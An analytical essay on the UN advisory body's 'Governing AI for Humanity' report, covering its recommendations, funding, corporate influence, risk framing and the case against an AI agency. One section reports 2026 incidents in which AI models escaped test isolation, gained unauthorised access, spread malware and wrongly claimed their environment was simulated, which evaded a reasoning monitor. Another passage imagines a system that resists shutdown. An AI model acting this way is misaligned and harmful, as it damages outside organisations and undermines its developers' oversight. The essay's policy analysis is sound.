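| 4. Capacity development network | Training centres affiliated with the UN | Partly the global fund | Protocols for sharing compute |
| 5. Global fund | An independent board | Public and private contributors | Possible safety testing of funded work |
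| 6. Data framework | A UN body such as its trade law commission, then governments and others | No budget given; the fund may help | Model contracts |
| 7. AI office | UN staff, some on loan from agencies | Existing UN resources first | None |

The recommendations would not require any government to join anything, pay, report an incident or change a law. The members explain that they saw little interest among states in an expensive new organisation and considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

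The scientific panel would sit for an initial three to five years, with any extension subject to the Secretary-General's review. Nominations would work much as they had for the Advisory Body. The experts would mostly summarise existing research. Each year they would report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, noting where scientists agree. Every quarter they would publish a digest on how AI could help achieve the SDGs, and from time to time they would issue reports on emerging issues, "in particular the emergence of new risks". This timetable favours development, because the digests come out on a fixed schedule, while a special report on risk depends on someone deciding that a risk is new. A steering committee would draw up the research agenda and oversee resources, but the members don't specify who would appoint it. Governments did create a panel, which published its first report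 in July 2026 (UN News, 2026).

The policy dialogue would meet twice a year, perhaps once on opportunities and once on risks. Governments would use part of each session to describe their own approaches and another part to hear from outsiders, "in particular, technology companies and civil society representatives". Participants would discuss the panel's reports and try to make national rules compatible. They would also voluntarily share AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of state agencies to respond. A failure that a company handled by itself would not qualify. The wording does not specify whether the company whose system failed or the government that handled the consequences would provide the information. The UN held the first session of a Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Inter Press Service.

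The standards exchange is a response to the growing number of AI standards. The main international standards bodies had adopted three by 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024, yet they share no agreed definition of fairness, safety or transparency. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, told the members that inconsistent standards raise their costs. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify missing ones, but it would not write standards itself. Four standards organisations (ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE) could lead a first summit and then meet annually. Kerry objected that the exchange would judge other bodies' standards as well as collect them, which he saw as a step towards global rule-making. The members acknowledge that the exchange also has a longer-term purpose, since formal safety standards could one day give an agency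 something to verify.

The capacity development network would link training centres, ideally one or two in each region. The centres would teach officials how to govern AI, offer online courses and fellowships, and lend compute and data to researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems. Because computers often stand idle, the members want centres to share them in time slots. They compare the result to a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory whose member states pool money and equipment. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for such a network by July 2026.

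The data framework is the most legalistic of the seven recommendations. A body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which writes model laws for commerce, would start a process to agree definitions, principles and standards for the data used to train AI, including where the data came from. The process could also produce model contracts and templates for data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on behalf of the people who supply it. The framework would not create new rights over data or change national privacy law. Its purpose is partly economic. In health care, for example, about half of the leading data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America, and a start-up elsewhere may have no lawful way to get comparable data. Critics of the interim report had asked for more on data.

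Lastly, a small AI office in the Secretariat would serve the panel and the dialogue, support the other arrangements and advise the Secretary-General. Its first-year tasks would include recruiting the panel, designing the fund, classifying risks and reviewing AI policies around the world. It would report its progress to member states every quarter. The office has the least independent purpose of the seven recommendations, but it would be involved in all the others, so whoever ran it would have considerable influence over which started first. Kerry accepted the case for an office that coordinated UN agencies and kept in touch with outsiders, provided it did not make policy.

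### The fund and its price

The global fund is the only recommendation with a funding estimate. The members say it needs $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions such as free computing time. They call the estimate indicative and do not show how they reached it, noting only that it is less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023.

The money would go to shared computers, tools for testing models, data sets for the SDGs and a library of models. The members have in mind small and medium-sized models, such as one that could train farmers in their own language, and facilities for adapting open-source models to local data. The money would not be enough to compete in developing frontier models. The members mention a company in the global South that spent $70 million on a single three-month training run, and at that price even $1 billion would pay for only about 14 runs.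 Users would pay reasonable fees towards running costs. The members describe the aim as putting "a floor under the AI divide", which is a more modest goal than closing it.

The sum is large by UN standards. The Joint SDG Fund, an existing pool for development projects, raised $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023, so the proposed fund would need between six and 17 times as much each year. The private sector had given the Joint SDG Fund $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. These figures, which the members report themselves, make their reliance on private contributions look optimistic. AI companies might be more generous with computing time than with cash, but the value of a donated service is hard to check, and a company could count spare capacity at its full list price.

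The Secretary-General later developed the proposal in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion over two to four years, mainly for countries with almost no AI capacity. That is between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, a range that includes the members' own. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for $3 billion, the top of his suggested range (UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026)). Five months later he was still preparing his recommendations for the fund.

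### Which concerns the recommendations serve

Three of the seven recommendations mainly serve development concerns: the network, the fund and the data framework, which the members group under the heading "common benefits". The panel, the dialogue, the standards exchange and the office could serve any concern. None of the seven deals only with frontier risk.

None of the seven recommendations deals only with rights and security either. Human rights appear throughout, for instance in the training of officials and the purposes of the dialogue. The members describe them as a commitment that runs through every recommendation, but that commitment has no budget or staff of its own. The treaty on autonomous weapons that the members support is in a box outside the seven, and they want the AI office to concentrate on civilian uses.

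The recommendations address frontier risk in three places. The panel can issue special reports on new risks and could commission research on when the world might need an agency. The dialogue would hear about serious incidents, and a footnote suggests that it could debate a ban on AI systems that nobody can control or contain. The office's list of first-year tasks makes "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" an early priority for the dialogue, which is close to the language governments and frontier developers used at the Seoul summit. All of these tasks are study or discussion, and none would let anyone inspect a model or delay its release.

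The balance between development and risk depends heavily on how the recommendations are counted. By main purpose, three are about development and none is about frontier risk. If any stated task counts, the two are roughly even. Six of the seven recommendations have a clear development task (all but the standards exchange), and six have a task concerned with risk or safety (all but the data framework), because the network would teach safety testing, the fund would pay for testing tools and the exchange would cover safety standards. Most of that safety work, though, would concern ordinary reliability rather than loss of control.

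Development has a smaller lead when measured by pages. The section on common benefits takes up about 11 and a half of the 25 pages of recommendations, or 46%. A box about the SDGs, mostly survey charts, fills two and a half of the section's pages, so the share partly reflects layout. After the recommendations, the report spends four pages, more than it gives the fund, on a possible agency that the members chose not to propose.

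Counting money gives the most lopsided answer, because only the fund has dollar figures attached. But two of the fund's five listed uses are about safe models and good governance, and the members do not divide the total among the five. Money also exaggerates the difference in priority, because a panel of volunteers can write a thorough report on loss of control for far less than it costs to equip one region with computers.

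The counts fit poorly with the theory that safety advocates steered the recommendations. People whose first worry was extinction could have asked for a standing group on loss of control or a research budget, neither of which would have required a treaty. They may have asked and lost. The counts fit the theory that members who worked on development prevailed, but they fit equally well with the theory that the members followed governments' wishes. Kerry noted that the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, both made development the main priority. The members could have arrived at the fund just by reading these resolutions, which governments had already approved.

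### What companies gain

Companies would take part in many of the proposed bodies. They would speak at the policy dialogue, sit on the standards exchange and have people on the board of the fund, alongside governments, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies. The AI office would consult them, and some of the network's fellows would spend time working for them. The advisory body's members don't propose barring company employees from the scientific panel or requiring its panelists to declare their interests. In return, companies would face no compulsory requirements, such as licences, audits or a duty to report accidents.

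Civil society groups get seats in the same places, and a standards body that excluded the people who build the systems would probably write poor standards. But formally equal access would favour the participants with the most staff. A large company can send a specialist to every session of the dialogue, the exchange and the fund's board, while a small digital rights group may have to choose one. The members propose no money to help smaller groups take part.

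Companies that contribute computing time, models and training to the fund would get a more tangible benefit, because thousands of developers in new markets would learn to work with their products. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that a fund built on such contributions could deepen the dependence it is supposed to reduce, because a country might gain access to AI but not control over it. He points out that even a local data centre may run on American chips, cloud services and models.

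The members intended the opposite effect, writing that giving more people the means to build and test models would help with worries about the power of "a handful of technology companies". The effect would depend on the terms of the gifts. Open models that a university can keep and modify would reduce dependence, while one-year credits for a single company's cloud service would increase it. The final report sets no such terms. The Secretary-General's 2025 plan goes a little further, with an advisory group for smaller donors and civil society that would work "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". But donors would also sit on the steering committee, and one of his funding ideas is a small voluntary contribution from large technology platforms on each transaction.

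### What the text says against them

Governing AI for Humanity is blunt about the industry, even though one of the advisory body's co-chairs worked at Google. The members write that nobody can leave AI to "the whims of markets alone". They describe the trade in training data as a "wild west" in which one operating principle is to grab data and hide it in opaque algorithms. They warn that hype and confusion can benefit large AI companies at the public's expense, and that research may follow financial interests now that so much of it happens inside companies. They also say international governance should involve stakeholders "without being captured by them", and repeat this warning when discussing the data framework.

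The report is sharper still in its box on open and closed models, where the members accuse companies of "open-washing", or advertising a model as open while withholding most of what an outsider would need to examine it. They also note that companies often cite safety as their reason for keeping details secret. A chart headed "Corporate interests and openness" places named products on a scale, with Google's PaLM at the fully closed end and OpenAI's GPT-3 among those available only through the company's own servers. The members call it essential for companies to disclose their training data, even if they disclose only key elements.

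One passage goes against the business interests of frontier developers. The members describe two futures, one in which fewer and fewer corporations build ever larger models and another in which many small and medium-sized models come from a variety of places. They write that their recommendations "seek to make the latter more likely". Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had no obvious reason to want that sentence, but it may not have worried them much, since a fund of $1 billion a year was unlikely to change the structure of the industry.

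The members rarely turn their criticism into proposals. The clearest case is competition law, one of the few tools that could break up a concentration of power. They mention it as a possible topic for a workshop on the margins of the dialogue, and elsewhere point out that competition policy belongs to national and regional authorities. They ask the scientific panel to coordinate work on a graded definition of openness. The strongest demands, for binding commitments on deepfakes and "binding norms" for AI developers, appear in boxes, not among the seven recommendations.

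So a company could sign the whole document without changing anything it does. This fits the theory of company influence, which predicts that the report would require little of companies. It also fits the terms of reference, under which members had to respect "industry prerogatives", and the members' own view that governments were not ready for more. But the recommendations impose no duties on governments either, and one might expect some to remain if corporate members had weakened the text to protect their employers.

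### What the wording can show about its authors

A close reader can tell which complaints in the report lead to proposals, but not who wrote a sentence, who opposed it or what it replaced. The mention of antitrust could be what remains of a stronger proposal that company members cut down. It could equally be a late addition that a critic of the industry secured despite objections from colleagues who thought the subject was outside the UN's remit. The members write that the report "has many authors", counting the hundreds of people they consulted, and some of the toughest language is in boxes that summarise those consultations.

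In its box on open models, Governing AI for Humanity states that open-source models are in most cases available through programming interfaces, without the original code. This is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning, which is that people can download the model and run it themselves. Murati of OpenAI or Rajani, formerly of Hugging Face, would probably have corrected the sentence if they had read it carefully. The uncorrected error suggests that the members with the most technical knowledge did not go through every line, and that someone else, perhaps in the secretariat, assembled at least this part of the text.

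## The report's account of risk and of an international AI agency

Most of the final report's material on frontier risk is outside its seven recommendations, in footnotes, boxes and a closing chapter on an agency that the members decided not to propose. This is partly because of how they chose to describe risk.

### Sorting risks by who could suffer

*Governing AI for Humanity* describes compiling a complete list of AI risks as "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too quickly. The Advisory Body starts instead from the people and things that AI could harm, which it calls a vulnerability-based approach. It argues that governments learn little from a label such as "risk to safety" and should ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable for the harm.

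In practice it is a box with 21 unranked entries under four headings. The entries for individuals cover dignity, health and safety, life chances such as jobs and housing, and civil liberties. Politics and society has nine entries, on subjects from elections to "fake friends", the economy has seven, and the environment has one, on energy, water and raw materials.

The members give the example of a chatbot that works as its designers intended. Someone who starts from the child using it, rather than from the technology, may notice that it is addictive, collects the child's data and does not speak the child's language. The members pass on several measures from their consultations, including compulsory assessments of how an AI system affects children. Starting from the people affected works well in cases like this, where the harm depends heavily on who they are.

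It works less well for loss of control. Suppose a company is testing a highly capable system, and the system copies itself to rented servers abroad, steals money to pay for them and resists attempts to switch it off. The company and whoever loses the money are at risk first. Who is harmed after that depends on what the system does next, which could be an attack on a power grid or nothing noticeable for months. The harm could occur anywhere with an internet connection. Only the question about accountability has a fairly clear answer, which is the company that ran the test.

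The consequences would also fall under separate entries in the members' box: physical safety, international security, critical infrastructure and perhaps elections. A different ministry would normally deal with each, and none of them could do much about the cause, a failure of containment at one company. No entry covers loss of control over an AI system or harm to humanity as a whole. The nearest is "loss of human autonomy", but it is listed with manipulation and nudging and seems to concern a person's freedom to decide. If a system might harm everybody, asking who is vulnerable would not help a government set priorities.

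The secretariat may have run into this problem when it turned the box into survey questions for AI experts. It defined several of its 14 areas of harm by their cause. One is "unintended autonomous actions by AI systems", with loss of human control as an example.

Still, vulnerability matters for preparation and recovery. A hospital with old software and no security staff would probably suffer more from a runaway system than a large bank would, and a poor country may have no agency able to respond. The members also describe their framework as open-ended, so anyone could add an entry on loss of control. Starting from particular groups of people suits rights and development concerns better than frontier risk, but this doesn't show that anyone chose the approach to play down frontier risk.

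### Extinction, loss of control and red lines

The word "extinction" appears twice in the report, in the summary and in the matching passage of the main text. In both places, the members say that during their consultations they met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and others who feared "darker futures", including extinction. Only the summary has a footnote linking to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. At least four of the 39 members had signed that statement themselves, but a reader could easily conclude that only outsiders feared extinction.

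The members write in the summary that they don't know whether the good or the bad future is more likely, and that they have focused on "near-term opportunities and risks". This focus was a sensible way to keep 39 people together, but it leaves out loss of control unless that is near. Elsewhere they sound less sure that loss of control is distant. In their opening case for global governance, they write that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs. When they propose the AI office, they see a "high probability" of breakthroughs that will dramatically change the available models.

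The summary and the main text also differ on what would happen if the risks became more acute. The members' calculations about institutions "may change" in the summary but "will change" in the main text.

*Governing AI for Humanity* mentions prohibitions on AI research only tentatively. The main text describes the restrictions on human cloning as the kind of red line that "may one day be needed" for AI research. In one footnote, the members write that red lines, "if and when" governments draw them, will need worldwide support and monitoring. They add that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems, arguably the most important to control, get more expensive. Another footnote suggests debating a ban on uncontainable systems and raises a possible rule that every system's effects must be traceable to someone legally responsible.

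The report's most practical passage makes risk thresholds an early priority for the policy dialogue. A risk threshold is a level of danger or capability at which a developer should add safeguards or stop. An agreement between governments on such thresholds would probably do more to address frontier risk than any of the seven recommendations as written. The members give the subject one sentence and suggest no thresholds.

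Governing AI for Humanity argues on legal and moral grounds that AI should not automate decisions to kill. The advisory body's members consider it "essential" to identify clear red lines for unlawful military uses, including relying on AI to select and attack targets by itself. They note that 120 member states support a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and they urge governments to finish negotiating one by 2026, as the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked. They also want states to make weapons manufacturers carry out legal and technical reviews of military AI.

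The members consider red lines essential for weapons but only possibly necessary, in the future, for research. The strength of the evidence may explain part of the difference, since military AI was a present concern and loss of control was still largely a forecast. The severity of the harm can't explain it, because extinction would be worse than anything an autonomous weapon could do. Politics may explain more, since 120 governments already agreed with the demand on weapons and no comparable group supported one on research. This is some of the best evidence in the text for the theory that the members wrote what they thought governments would accept. But the theory of company influence predicts the same contrast, because a weapons treaty would have burdened the frontier developers much less than a ban on certain kinds of model.

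### The argument against an agency for now

The members argue against an agency in several places, and some of their arguments are stronger than others. They write that the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far". They attribute this view to their consultations, where they heard that governments would first have to accept treaty obligations. Inspectors need a rule to check against, and in 2024 no such rule existed for advanced AI.

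This is the most persuasive part of the argument, but institutions sometimes come before the rules. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before governments concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose safeguards it now verifies. The members' report that nobody had made the case is also slightly odd, since their terms of reference invited them to consider it. Views in the consultations also differed, and some organisations asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

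The members were probably right that governments in 2024 had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. That is a reason to expect that governments would have rejected an agency, but not a reason to think the world could do without one. The members served in a personal capacity, so they could have recommended an agency before governments wanted it. Guterres had spoken in favour of an agency inspired by the IAEA in June 2023, but he fully endorsed the members' recommendations the day they came out, according to TRT World's *10 things to know about UN’s ‘Governing AI for Humanity’ report* (2024).

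The longest part of the argument compares AI with other subjects that governments manage through international bodies.

| Model | What it offers | Why the members think it fits AI imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections, in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology | Nuclear work needs specific materials, and states control much of them; AI is spread across industry, and AI weapons may be cheap and easy to hide |
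| CERN | Shared money, talent and equipment | AI needs a more distributed approach than fundamental physics |
| International Civil Aviation Organization and International Maritime Organization | Safety rules that national authorities apply | Aircraft and ships are established technologies with civilian uses that are easy to separate from military ones |
| Financial Stability Board and Financial Action Task Force | Warnings, common standards and pressure on reputations, without a treaty | No specific objection |

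Because of these differences, governments could not simply copy an existing agency, but the differences do not show that an agency for AI would fail. The members themselves advise readers to ask which functions the world needs instead of searching for the best analogy. They also recommended a scientific panel with a tailored design, although they had concluded that no existing panel was "perfectly suited" to AI, so they evidently did not think an imperfect precedent ruled out a new institution when they wanted one.

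The financial bodies fit awkwardly with the rest of the members' argument. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money-laundering, and the members praise its speed and flexibility. But it began as the kind of small group that they criticise in AI governance for leaving out 118 countries.

For frontier systems, the nuclear comparison is closer than the members acknowledge. They are right that "AI" is an amorphous term and that many applications need no special equipment. But training the most capable models requires huge amounts of compute, and by the members' own figures, two countries have half of the world's hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. An inspector could find such a building more easily than a piece of software. The comparison weakens with time, because a capability that only a few companies can afford today may be cheap enough for many others in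 a few years.

Among their historical examples, the members trace the control of chemical weapons over 94 years, from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Limits on gene-splicing, another of their examples, came faster. In 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to match the level of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, without waiting for an international agency. The resulting limits in effect prohibited some experiments that nobody could be sure of containing. Of the precedents in the report, this one comes closest to a rule on frontier risk, but the members do not base a proposal for AI on it.

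### The warning about waiting

Soon after these comparisons, the members warn that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that waiting for a threat to emerge "may mean that any response will come too late". They still recommend something close to waiting, and try to reconcile this with their warning by arguing that regular scientific assessments and policy dialogue would ensure that "the world is not surprised".

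This works if the warning comes early and governments can then act quickly, and there are reasons to doubt both. The scientific panel would mostly summarise existing research, and governments would share incidents voluntarily. Neither would have a right to see what a company had discovered in its laboratory. The members suggest that the panel could commission research on the need for an agency as part of its quarterly digests, but the digests described in the recommendation are about the SDGs. The members also do not say who would declare that AI had become dangerous enough to need an agency.

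After a declaration, governments would still have to decide whether to begin a formal process, then negotiate the agency's powers, ratify an agreement and hire inspectors. The members do not estimate how long any of these steps would take, although their terms of reference mentioned timelines as well as functions and form.

The members could have reduced the problem without proposing an agency. They could have recommended, for instance, that lawyers draft its founding agreement in advance, or that governments settle what they would do in the first weeks after a serious warning. These preparations would have required little effort and committed nobody to using them. Without them, governments that follow the members' advice may act too late, which is the danger the members warned about.

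### What an agency would do and what would trigger it

The members list six possible functions for an agency:

- setting standards and norms for AI safety
- monitoring systems that could threaten international peace and security or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law
- receiving and investigating reports of incidents or misuse, and reporting serious breaches
- verifying that parties comply with international obligations
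- coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents
- promoting cooperation on peaceful uses of AI

The list omits enforcement, licences for new models and the power to stop a training run, although the members mention enforcement powers at the start of the same discussion. In this respect, the members imagined a weaker agency than OpenAI had proposed in 2023. That fits poorly with the theory that companies weakened the text, unless OpenAI had changed its mind or never meant its proposal seriously.

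In the chapter on severe risk, the members also suggest that governments could commit to pooling resources for AI research and sharing its benefits "as part of the bargain", so that poorer countries would get something in return for accepting controls. The IAEA similarly helps states to use nuclear technology peacefully.

The members think three developments could justify starting work on an agency. One is the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems. Another is the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state. The last is any indication that AI systems have qualities that suggest "superintelligence" is emerging. The members do not define this term, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task.

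The footnote on possible bans covers some of the same systems. Governments would therefore begin building an agency to enforce the bans when the systems it should prevent were already expected or, in the case of untraceable systems, already in use.

### The triggers and the events of 2026

In 2026, frontier developers disclosed several incidents similar to the containment failures that concerned the members. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests.

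In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident. In each case, testers had given a model a fictional target to break into and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

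Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger evidence, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

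According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August in which the same model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This time, the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

OpenAI's July incident, which involved the model-hosting company Hugging Face, showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

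These events also show the weakness of sorting risks by victim. A government that started with risks to children or marginalised communities would not have looked first at a security company's database, or at how one of Anthropic's contractors had set up its tests.

Whether the models were "uncontainable" depends on the environment they were running in. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that should have held them. Anthropic's models went through an opening that people had left by mistake, and the company believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. None of the disclosures describes a model that its developer could not switch off, which is probably what most people would mean by "uncontrollable". But a developer also has to notice that something is wrong, and Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, which took place in January, until August. One type of monitor,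 which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

The question is harder still because the members refer only to the "prospect" of such systems. Signatories of the May 2023 extinction statement could have said that this prospect existed before the Advisory Body met, while a government opposed to an agency could still deny it in December 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives some support to the first view. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain frontier training runs, and it treats safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration. A developer that cannot yet make such an argument can hardly rule out losing control.

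The members do not specify who must be able to do the tracing in their trigger for untraceable systems. Anthropic could trace all four of its incidents from its own records, and they took place in tests, not in deployed products, which suggests that the trigger has not been met. However, the affected organisations may have had no way to identify the attacker before Anthropic notified them. Models that people can download and run anonymously also existed well before September 2024, and several appear in the members' chart of open and closed systems. If misuse of such a model counts, the trigger was arguably met before the members wrote it.

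The most relevant evidence on superintelligence concerns the speed of AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

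People expect AI that helps to build better AI to be one of the main routes to superintelligence, so some would call this an indication of it. Others would say that a company has not built a superintelligence just because better tools let its staff work twice as fast. The members name no test, measurement or level of ability, so their text cannot settle the disagreement.

A more precise threshold would not remove all disagreement. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research, and its August 2026 risk report assessed the models it had in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. So even specialists with access to internal data were unsure whether the models had crossed a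 threshold that one company wrote for a single kind of risk. The members' triggers are much vaguer and cover every developer in the world. The members may have left them vague on purpose, since they call them only "possible thresholds" and a precise threshold might have pressured governments to act.

A UN panel would also have less evidence than METR had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A panel relying on the published version would learn METR's conclusion but could check little of the reasoning behind it. To judge whether a trigger had been met, the panel would need access that none of the seven recommendations would provide.

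## Earlier drafts, consultations and members' own publications as sources of the text

*Governing AI for Humanity* does not credit passages to individual members, but readers can trace some passages through earlier documents. The members had written about AI before Guterres appointed them, and they later published an interim report and asked for comments on it. Only ideas missing from the interim report could have come from the consultations that followed it.

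### From seven functions to seven recommendations

The interim report came out two months after the Advisory Body began work and was about 30 pages long, according to Tech Policy Press. The final report is about 100 pages long with its annexes. Both contain the same five principles, none of which mentions safety or extreme risk. The principles call for AI governance that includes and benefits everyone, serves the public interest, develops in step with data governance, connects governments and other stakeholders in a universal network, and rests on the UN Charter, human rights law and commitments such as the SDGs.

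The interim report also listed seven functions that international institutions might perform. The members ranked them by "hardness", meaning roughly how far each would bind the participants. The softest was scanning the horizon and building scientific consensus. The next four were making national rules compatible, mediating between standards and safety frameworks, helping people to develop and use AI (with rules on liability and the testing of models across borders), and sharing data, compute and talent for the SDGs. The two hardest were reporting and peer review, and setting norms and holding others to them.

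The final recommendations follow this ranking fairly closely, except for the hardest functions, reporting and compliance. The scientific panel, policy dialogue and standards exchange match the three softest functions, and the network, fund and data framework match the work on data, compute and talent. For reporting, the members propose only that participants in the dialogue report serious incidents voluntarily. They list compliance as a possible task for an agency that they decided not to propose.

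| Subject | Interim report | Final report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Five | The same five, with more emphasis on human rights | Kept |
| Training data | A principle and part of one function | A separate data framework | Added |
| Pooled computing | A "distributed-CERN" | The same idea, plus a network and a fund to pay for it | Extended |
| Liability for harm | Part of one function | No recommendation | Dropped |
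| Reporting and peer review | A function | Voluntary sharing of serious incidents | Softened |
| Compliance and accountability | The hardest function | A possible task for a future agency | Softened |
| Loss of control | A risk that the members could not rule out | A possible reason to start work on an agency | Made conditional |

In the headline of a December 2023 press release, the UN described the functions as tasks for a "potential institution on AI governance". Nine months later, the members had divided most of these tasks among several small bodies and left the hardest ones unassigned. This might be because of the comments they received, pressure from governments, advice from the secretariat or second thoughts, but a change of membership cannot explain it.

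The data framework has the best-documented history. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reports that people who commented on the interim report wanted new functions to put its principle on data into practice. They also thought the interim report had not explained how the way companies source training data, and their secrecy about it, threaten rights and concentrate economic power. The members then proposed a framework covering the origin of training data and access to it. They also traced their survey of existing AI agreements, which produced the figure of 118 missing countries, to requests for more detail on what already existed.

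Neither the comments nor the final report explains why the recommendations leave out liability, though the report still shows it in a chart of the earlier functions. According to the members' summary, accountability and remedies for harm were a common concern in the consultations, which ought to have strengthened the case for keeping the subject. Company members may have wanted it out, since liability rules decide who pays when a product causes damage and could have cost AI developers a great deal. Governments may also have wanted it out, since they normally settle liability in national law, or the members may have thought the UN could do little about it within a year.

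On enforcement, the members cite feedback that they say called for treaty obligations first. They do not report how many people took this view or which sectors those people came from. Other organisations wanted an entity with real powers, so the members had to choose, and the feedback cannot fully explain their choice.

### How the wording on extreme risk changed

In the interim report, the members wrote that they could not rule out a rogue AI escaping control and posing even larger risks than AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation. They gave this as one reason to create a global capacity to monitor AI and respond quickly to emergencies. The final report has no equivalent sentence. It attributes fears of extinction to people the members met, and says uncontrollable systems might one day justify creating an agency.

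The changes between drafts are mixed evidence that safety advocates pushed to make this material more prominent. If Tallinn or Zeng fought for stronger wording after December 2023, they succeeded only in part. The final report spends more pages on what an agency might do, with examples from nuclear, chemical and biological controls, and is more specific about what might lead governments to create one. But the members no longer present loss of control as a reason to build an institution now.

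A warning about society changed in a similar way. DTH-Lab, a group that works on digital technology and health, quotes the Advisory Body as writing that AI's role in "disintermediating aspects of life that are core to human development" could fundamentally change how communities function. This means that AI might come between people in relationships that help them grow up and live together. The final report's version, the passage on AI as a person's main conversation partner, is more concrete but attributes the strongest claim to "some Advisory Body members".

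In both cases, a statement by the whole body became the view of a smaller group. Such a change could easily occur in a text that needs only majority support but that its authors want everyone to sign. Members who disagree with a speculative claim can accept it more readily when it is attributed to someone else. But these are only two examples, and the editors may only have wanted to make clear whose opinion each claim was.

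### Who the members consulted

The public could comment through an online form due to close on 31 March 2024. A comment on the EA Forum post *Have your say on the future of AI regulation* reported that the UN had extended the deadline. More than 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent over 250 submissions.

Members also publicised the consultation. In *Making AI work for everyone*, Hall and Hawes (2024) invited readers to "join the global conversation", so Wendy Hall was both asking for comments and preparing to receive them. Such invitations tend to reach people who already follow the member's work, which may lead to submissions that resemble that member's views even if nobody tried to steer them.

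Many submissions arrived late in the process. Several organisations dated theirs between 28 and 31 March, after the members' meeting in Geneva, and at least one followed in May. The members met in person only once more, in Singapore at the end of May. They worked part-time and there were hundreds of documents to read, so the secretariat probably prepared summaries. If it did, its choices affected which comments the members noticed.

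The members also consulted people at meetings. They count more than 40 engagements, while the advisory body's web page gives more than 50. The annex to the final report lists 47, including the World Economic Forum in Davos, a G7 meeting in Trento, a BRICS academic forum, an AI assembly in Riyadh and a visit to Silicon Valley. The annex describes the trips to China and to Brussels and Paris as visits by the Tech Envoy's office.

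The annex lists 15 of the 47 engagements under Europe and seven under North America, but only three under Latin America and two under Africa. Another ten are "global", including three briefings for all UN member states, and the annex counts a dialogue between the OECD and the African Union as European. African governments therefore had chances to speak beyond the two engagements listed under Africa. Even so, many of the engagements were in the regions that already dominated other AI initiatives.

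Some meetings took place at members' own institutions. In February, the Advisory Body held an engagement at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, where Anna Abramova directs the AI centre. In April, a symposium took place at Stanford, where Marietje Schaake works, a day after the Silicon Valley visit. Members may therefore have influenced the report because their ties affected who else the body heard, as well as through what they wrote. The annex lists events and dates but does not name the companies the delegation met in Silicon Valley.

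### The subjects of the deep dives

More than 500 experts took part in "deep dives", sessions on particular subjects held between 29 March and 24 May. The final report says there were 18, but its annex lists 19. Counting the two agriculture sessions on 30 April as one would give 18, but the two standards sessions also took place on a single day, and counting those as one too would give 17.

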